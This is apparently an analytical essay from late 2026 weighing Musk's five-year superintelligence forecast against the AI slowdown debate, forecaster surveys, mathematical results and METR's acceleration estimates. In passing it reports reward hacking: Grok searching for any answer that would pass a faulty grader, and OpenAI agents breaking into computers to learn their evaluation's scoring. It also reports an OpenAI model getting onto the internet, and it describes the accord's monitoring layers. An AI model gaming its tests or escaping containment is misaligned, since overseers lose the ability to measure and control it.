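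Musk said in late 2025 that he would certainly slow AI down if he could, which suggests that he sincerely wanted a slowdown. The remark gives little indication of what he was prepared to give up for one.

### What Musk did next

Amodei's essay contained a promise about his own company, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it. Musk's three words committed SpaceXAI to nothing.

Three days later he repeated his own proposal for rivals to test each other's models, as International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reported. The July version of the proposal would delay each new model by only a week or two. It might catch dangerous faults, but it would hardly affect how fast companies train the next model, and Amodei was worried about that speed.

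On 29 September Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for xAI. President Trump had invited the heads of the big technology companies to lunch, and five others also signed: Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord is named after the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence".

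*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave properly, in training and in use, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor. A committee of independent directors should receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

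The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This was the closest they came to the regular calls Musk had proposed in July, but the accord assigns testing to auditors rather than rival companies.

These promises would be useful if SpaceXAI kept them, especially because its chatbot had repeatedly gone wrong after changes to its instructions. But nobody can enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies accepted no limit on how fast they could train more capable models. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

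Musk sat at Trump's left at the lunch and afterwards talked to reporters about the benefits of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). He again predicted an "age of abundance" and a universal high income, and said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets himself. A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job," and Musk answered that jobs have always changed.

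By 10 October Musk was reading the training records of a new version of Grok. At a gathering of Tesla owners at the Texas factory, he said the grading program had marked some of Grok's correct answers as wrong. The model then searched for any answer that would pass, and its written reasoning read like someone with a gun to their head, according to Mydrivers. Musk agreed with Anthropic that people should treat AI well, and worried that a superintelligence might take revenge for mistreatment. He still expected a good outcome, but said nobody should take a superintelligence's safety for granted.

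Whether or not Grok can suffer, Musk had described a practical safety problem. A model that is rewarded for passing a test rather than for being right learns to pass the test. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into computers to find out how their evaluation was scored. Correcting faulty tests takes time, so Musk had found a good example of what a company could do with a slower schedule. But in Mydrivers' report of the talk, he drew a lesson about kindness and didn't mention speed.

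So SpaceXAI was still developing a new model four weeks after Musk endorsed a slowdown. That alone doesn't make him a hypocrite, because Amodei had asked companies to slow down, not to stop training. To judge whether SpaceXAI slowed, an outsider would need its schedules from before and after 12 September, which AI companies don't publish. Amodei's evaluators would provide that information, and Musk could have settled the question by inviting them in.

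Musk kept arguing for speed on other grounds. In October he told Walter Isaacson that no individual could stop the race, and in December he was still saying that only superintelligent robots could save America from collapse.

### Trump's refusal

Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) described the first big obstacle to a slowdown, Trump's opposition, which came the day after Musk's post. At his resort in Ireland, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He allowed that there could be guardrails but said that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that wouldn't happen.

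On the day of the accord, Trump was firmer. He promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Even the industry wasn't united. The article notes that Huang, who sells the chips, and Zuckerberg, who runs one of the companies that would have to slow down, had played down the fear of runaway AI.

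### Antitrust law

A president who doesn't want a slowdown is a particular problem because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. A company may slow down on its own, and several may do so at the same time if each decides independently, but they risk breaking the law if they agree on a common pace.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that competitors can't excuse such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

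Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that companies could work together on safety. Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both have a point, because OpenAI can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but an agreement among competitors to limit how fast they develop AI probably needs the government's approval.

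On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They based their claim on the company leaders' public support for slowing down, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Musk's endorsement, "Dario is right", may therefore have legal consequences for his company.

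The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement and that it harmed them. Three approving words are weak evidence of a deal, because people often agree with an essay without arranging anything with its author. Harm would be harder still to show if the companies kept releasing better models at the same rate. SpaceXAI could defend itself by proving that Musk's endorsement changed nothing, though that would embarrass him publicly.

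Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Company lawyers who read about it will tell their executives to say less to each other, including about dangers that everyone would be better off discussing.

### Amodei's plan for a law

Legislation would remove most of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. His proposal would also let the government block risky training. Under a speed limit on AI that builds AI, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help create the next one.

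How much such a wait would slow a company depends on how fast it was going:

new pace ÷ old pace = *t* ÷ (*t* + *w*)

Here *t* is the number of days a company normally takes to produce a much stronger model, and *w* is the wait. A company that takes 120 days would fall to 67% of its old pace with a 60-day wait, and to 57% with a 90-day wait. If AI had cut the time to 30 days, a 60-day wait would reduce the pace to a third. The rule would therefore have most effect when AI was improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei thinks people are likeliest to lose track of it. (The effect would be smaller if the company got useful work done during the wait.)

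On 1 December, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That month, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, had called it "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it to keep competitors out.

Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a bill he said Anthropic had written. The bill would classify any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. He conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

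He was right about the number. A thousand H100 chips, at their theoretical speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would need:

10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

Real training runs are slower, so five or six months is more realistic. Those chips would cost about $25 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A fixed threshold will catch more companies every year as chips get cheaper, but Congress could solve that by raising it regularly.

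The charge of regulatory capture is fair when applied to rules that mostly create paperwork, since Anthropic can hire many lawyers and a start-up can't. It is much weaker when applied to the speed limit, which would first affect the company with the strongest models, and in 2026 that was often Anthropic.

Critics who wanted stricter rules also distrusted Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He thought people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Sacks and Karpf both suspected a company of writing its own rules, but Sacks wanted to protect smaller companies from regulation, while Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself.

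Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A slowdown of two or three months per model may be enough if careful work is all it takes to make AI safe, but not if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

### What had slowed by December

By early December neither the companies nor Congress had agreed on a limit. OpenAI had halted its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September, but it did so because one of them had got onto the internet, and its competitors carried on. Altman also put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI launched a large set of new products on 29 September and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu.

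Amodei's own description of the pace in November was that "now everything is happening faster".

The events of the autumn give some support to Musk's July claim that nobody could slow AI. His evidence in July was mostly about himself. The autumn was a better test because the heads of three leading companies all said they wanted to go slower. Twelve weeks later, there was no sign that the industry had slowed down.

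Still, the reasons were ordinary. The president said no, the law discouraged companies from making a deal, and Congress didn't pass a rule instead. People could choose differently, particularly after a worse accident than the one at Hugging Face. Twelve weeks is also very little time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated for about five years before agreeing in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground.

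There was even some progress with China, which people usually cite as the reason a slowdown can't work. Amodei noted in November that the White House had set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. The hotline means the two governments have at least begun to treat AI accidents as a shared problem, although it doesn't slow development.

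## The five-year forecast against the evidence by December 2026

Musk's date seemed less far-fetched in December than it had in July. Between those months, AI systems settled several famous problems in mathematics, and an outside evaluator concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Some forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier by a year or more. But a large panel of experts had predicted that a less demanding milestone than Musk's would arrive around 2050, and AI still did badly at work that nobody can score automatically.

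### What other people forecast

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as an AI on general sale that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do this on at least 90% of the useful mental tasks in each job, at no more than five times the person's cost.

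Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of them would agree that such a system existed. The median expert estimate was 80%. Assuming this did happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Superforecasters also estimated 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. These experts gave AGI a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050 and about a 20% chance by 2039. They also gave only an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, and AI that exceeded all human intelligence would surely matter that much.

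The same survey gives reason to suspect that the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress. METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos.

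Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that experts had underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Applying the same ratio to Musk's five years gives a range of 2031 to 2041. A rule that worked over 18 months may not work over five years, but it is more favorable to Musk's forecast than his own record is.

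Anthropic put most of the same questions to the public and to its own staff in August. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff and 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It adds that an economic model run on each person's answers gave median American growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Even the answers from Anthropic's staff, who work with some of the best models and profit if those models succeed, implied slower growth than the 27% a year in Musk's illustration of abundance.

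Other AI executives have mostly forecast when AI will match a single person. At a Davos discussion chaired by Minton Beddoes in January 2026, Demis Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AI having all of a person's mental abilities by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei broadly stood by his earlier forecast that a model able to match Nobel laureates in many fields would arrive in 2026 or 2027. In November OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, as soon as 2027.

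The boldest research group is the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

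These forecasters change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Willingness to revise is good in a forecaster, but it also means their next update could move the dates later again.

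Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other reactions from November. Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also gave a section to the many people who remained sceptical.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | What would happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
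| Musk | July | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | "Around five years" |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April to May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming it does so before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | April to May | The same | 2047 |
| Anthropic staff, in Sacher and colleagues | August | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% say yes |
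| American adults, in the same report | August | The same | 39% say yes |
| Hassabis | January | AI has all of a person's mental abilities by the end of the decade | 50% chance |
| Amodei | January | AI matches Nobel laureates in many fields | 2026 or 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | 2027, without a slowdown |

These dates refer to different milestones, so they don't show that Musk's forecast falls somewhere in the middle. A superhuman AI researcher only has to outperform people in one occupation, and a company could build one without ever selling it. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and good at every desk job, and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies, which people could argue about for years after the system was built.

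A Nobel-level discovery needs only one success. An AI could make one and still be unable to run a school.

The panel's AGI is a weaker milestone than Musk's if he meant that AI will do more and better useful thinking than all people combined. It is harder in one respect than a milestone based on computing operations, because the world's chips could perform more operations than all human brains while AI still performed worse than a good lawyer.

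The respondents also had different evidence when they answered. The panel finished in May, before the public could use Fable 5. Anthropic's staff and the public answered before the autumn's mathematical results, while Lifland and colleagues wrote after most of them. Some of the gap between 2050 and 2027 therefore comes from six months of new developments.

### Mathematics after July

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer separate the best models. But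 the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not have shown that AI could do math that people couldn't.

On 5 October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. These concerned how quickly a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and how quickly it can find the shortest routes between all points in a network. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

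The result matters to theorists because they had based a great deal of work on those assumptions, but it will hardly speed up anyone's computer. The number of steps for the list problem falls from about *n*² to *n*^1.9992, which saves less than 2% for a list of a billion numbers, before counting any extra overhead.

In November OpenAI claimed to have determined how fast a computer can multiply two very large matrices, or square tables of numbers. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026), multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations, and no fewer. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so a practical method this fast would speed up AI. But earlier record-breaking methods were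 faster only for matrices too large for any real computer, and the exponent alone doesn't show whether the new method has the same limitation.

The same day, OpenAI gave a full answer to how many operations are needed to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used throughout electronics. In the standard model, it takes about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations, compared with the *n* log *n* that engineers had used since the 1960s. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) reports that a computer has checked the proof.

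Pure mathematics changed just as fast. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem by constructing a counterexample. The problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) describes it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, is whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of that space within itself.

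These are the closest thing yet to evidence for Musk's claim. No one who had tried these problems had solved them, so on them AI did better than all human effort so far. But only a tiny share of people had ever tried, and it was people who posed the questions, which is a large part of mathematics. And unlike a proof, a drug that works in theory still has to go through years of trials.

### Judgement, long tasks and robots

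Researchers have to choose which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make this judgment, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human and 50% for guessing.

Sixty per cent of 92 is about 55 pairs, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25. The best model's score may therefore be partly luck, particularly since it was the best of several. Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), is consistent with this. Two newer models scored near chance and one below it, although they were much better at mathematics than the earlier models.

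The test is small and covers one field. The experts could also be wrong about which project would succeed, and a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks for disagreeing. But METR found something similar when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

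A good explanation for the pattern is that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. This works well when a computer can check a proof or run a program thousands of times a day, but badly when nobody knows for two years whether a research direction was good.

Long projects are also hard because errors accumulate. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks of about three hours each, and a model succeeds at each task 80% of the time. If nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete the whole project about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A model that finds and fixes its own errors will do much better, so the ability to correct errors matters as much as cleverness.

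Robots made progress too. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, though this was a proof of concept on a narrow job. When Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). If Musk's five-year forecast is only about thinking, it could come true even if robots remain weak. But his next sentence, that there won't be anything AI can't do better than humans, also requires robots to outperform people at physical work.

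### Is AI better than 90% of programmers?

Musk told Minton Beddoes that AI already wrote software better than at least 90% of professionals, and would soon pass 99%. After that, he said in The Economist's recording, it would reach "Stockfish level". Stockfish is a chess program that easily beats the world's best player, even when it runs on a phone.

Musk was probably too cautious about short, well-defined problems. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the leading university programming contest, and the best human team solved 11. Few professional programmers could solve nearly that many.

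A programmer's job also includes finding out what a customer needs, deciding what to build and keeping old systems running, and nobody has compared AI with a representative sample of professionals on all of that. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) offer a sensible test in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They define an "automated coder" as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI as far ahead of programmers as Stockfish is ahead of grandmasters would pass easily, since nobody needs a grandmaster to check Stockfish's moves. In August, the three forecasters were still predicting when an AI would pass.

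Writing code faster also speeds up the rest of the work less than one might expect. In the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, one reader gave an example from product work. Cheaper code let the reader's team test more ideas, but it found good ones about as often as before. If coding takes a share *c* of someone's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

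speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *c*) + *c* ÷ *s*)

With half the time spent on coding, an eightfold gain in coding makes the job only 1.8 times as fast. Even free, instant code could not do better than double it. (AI can of course help with the other half as well.)

Musk made a broader claim about desk work, saying AI would "very soon" do any job that involves a person at a computer or on a phone. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a survey of how people use its models. The Decoder summarized the main result in its headline, *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. Over 35% of respondents expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year.

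Those numbers are remarkable, but they cover only half the work for half the users, and people who use Claude probably have jobs that suit it. The Decoder also points out that a job is usually more than its separate tasks, because someone has to carry knowledge from one task to the next. By December, Musk's claim about programmers was defensible if it meant writing code on request. His claim about every desk job was still a forecast, and "very soon" is too vague to disprove.

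### AI speeding up AI research

The best argument for the five-year forecast is that AI is helping to build its successors. If it does that well enough, progress will speed up, and forecasts based on past trends will give dates that are too late.

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains METR's reasoning. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic, studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the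 acceleration, and was confident that the acceleration was not due to faster growth in training compute.

METR also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Outsiders can't properly check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

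Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help researchers must be getting if the estimate is right. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her argument goes like this:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Computing power hasn't sped up, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total.
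2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, and researchers need to get four to nine times as much done.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. However, people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Cotra warned that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

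Whether it does depends on how much each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The waits add up to:

12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

In theory, an unlimited number of AI generations could fit into Musk's five years. If ideas were running out and each generation took 10% longer than the last, only four would fit. Nobody has measured the trend well enough to know whether each generation takes more or less time than the one before.

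A second piece of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

A fall in loss seven times as large doesn't mean a model has seven times the intelligence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write programs. Broader measures of ability didn't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized that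 this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

### What could make five years wrong

The acceleration may have a more mundane cause. The pseudonymous writer gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, loss would fall steeply for a while and then return to roughly its earlier trend.

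The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar case about Anthropic in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough to have caused it. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025. If that happened only because Anthropic adopted the same technique later, the speed-up was a one-time gain and won't compound.

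This is the most important objection to METR's report, and the public version lacks the evidence to answer it fully. METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from every developer, as one would expect if Anthropic had partly been catching up. But METR's staff saw the private data and still thought AI was now the main cause.

A shortage of computing power could limit even a real speed-up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, but that an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, was "far from inevitable". Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and ten times as many ideas would need more tests. Davidson thought that a doubling without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest version of this worry, but that the shortage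 could come later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, which companies can't build until they have the hardware.

Poor research judgment could be another limit. If models can run any experiment but can't identify the ones worth running, people will still have to choose, and they can't choose ten times as fast. Models could partly compensate by trying everything, but only if computing power were cheap.

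A rough calculation shows how much progress would have to accelerate for Musk to be right. Suppose the panel's median of 2050 meant 24 years of progress at the pace of early 2026. At twice that pace, the same progress would take 12 years, until 2038. To fit into five years, it would have to average nearly five times the early 2026 pace. The panel had probably allowed for some acceleration, which raises the requirement, and it may have been too pessimistic, which lowers it. Either way, the doubling that METR found would have to grow to move the date from 2050 to 2031.

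AI that automates AI research would still have to learn medicine, law and plumbing, and companies would have to build enough chips to run vast numbers of copies.

### What to watch for from 2027 to 2031

METR's task lengths offer an early check. According to Newsroom America, the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart. Starting from Mythos's 3.1 hours in May 2026, and assuming the same pace at 80% success, the time to reach a longer task is:

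months = 4 × log₂(hours ÷ 3.1)

That puts tasks that take a 40-hour week at about August 2027, a working month at about April 2028, and a 2,000-hour working year in mid-2029. The median expert on the panel didn't expect even an eight-hour task until 2030.

In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI's goal was to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

| By | More confidence in 2031 | Less confidence in 2031 |
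|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | A leading company lets AI run its research without human researchers | AI still can't make an important advance in training by itself |
| End of 2027 | Models finish week-long software tasks 80% of the time | They can't yet manage two days |
| March 2028 | OpenAI has its automated researcher, and outside evaluators agree | OpenAI postpones or redefines the goal |
| End of 2028 | Models pick good research projects as reliably as experts | They still score near chance on tests like TASTE |
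| End of 2028 | About 250 million H100-equivalents are running | Fewer than 130 million are |
| End of 2029 | Humanoid robots do ordinary assembly jobs without supervision | They still work mainly in demonstrations |
| End of 2030 | AI has made a Nobel-level discovery in medicine or physics, and most office workers say it can do most of their job | Its great discoveries are still nearly all in mathematics and computing |
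| July 2031 | AI does more than half the mental work in most professions | It does well under half |

The chip figures are projections of AI compute at the end of 2028, assuming it doubles every nine months or, at a slower pace, every year from the end of 2025.

The observations for 2027 deserve the most weight, because fitting so much progress into five years would require it to accelerate early. The table would be harder to use if governments or companies deliberately held back their strongest models, since several milestones could then slip by years even if Musk was right about what the technology could do.
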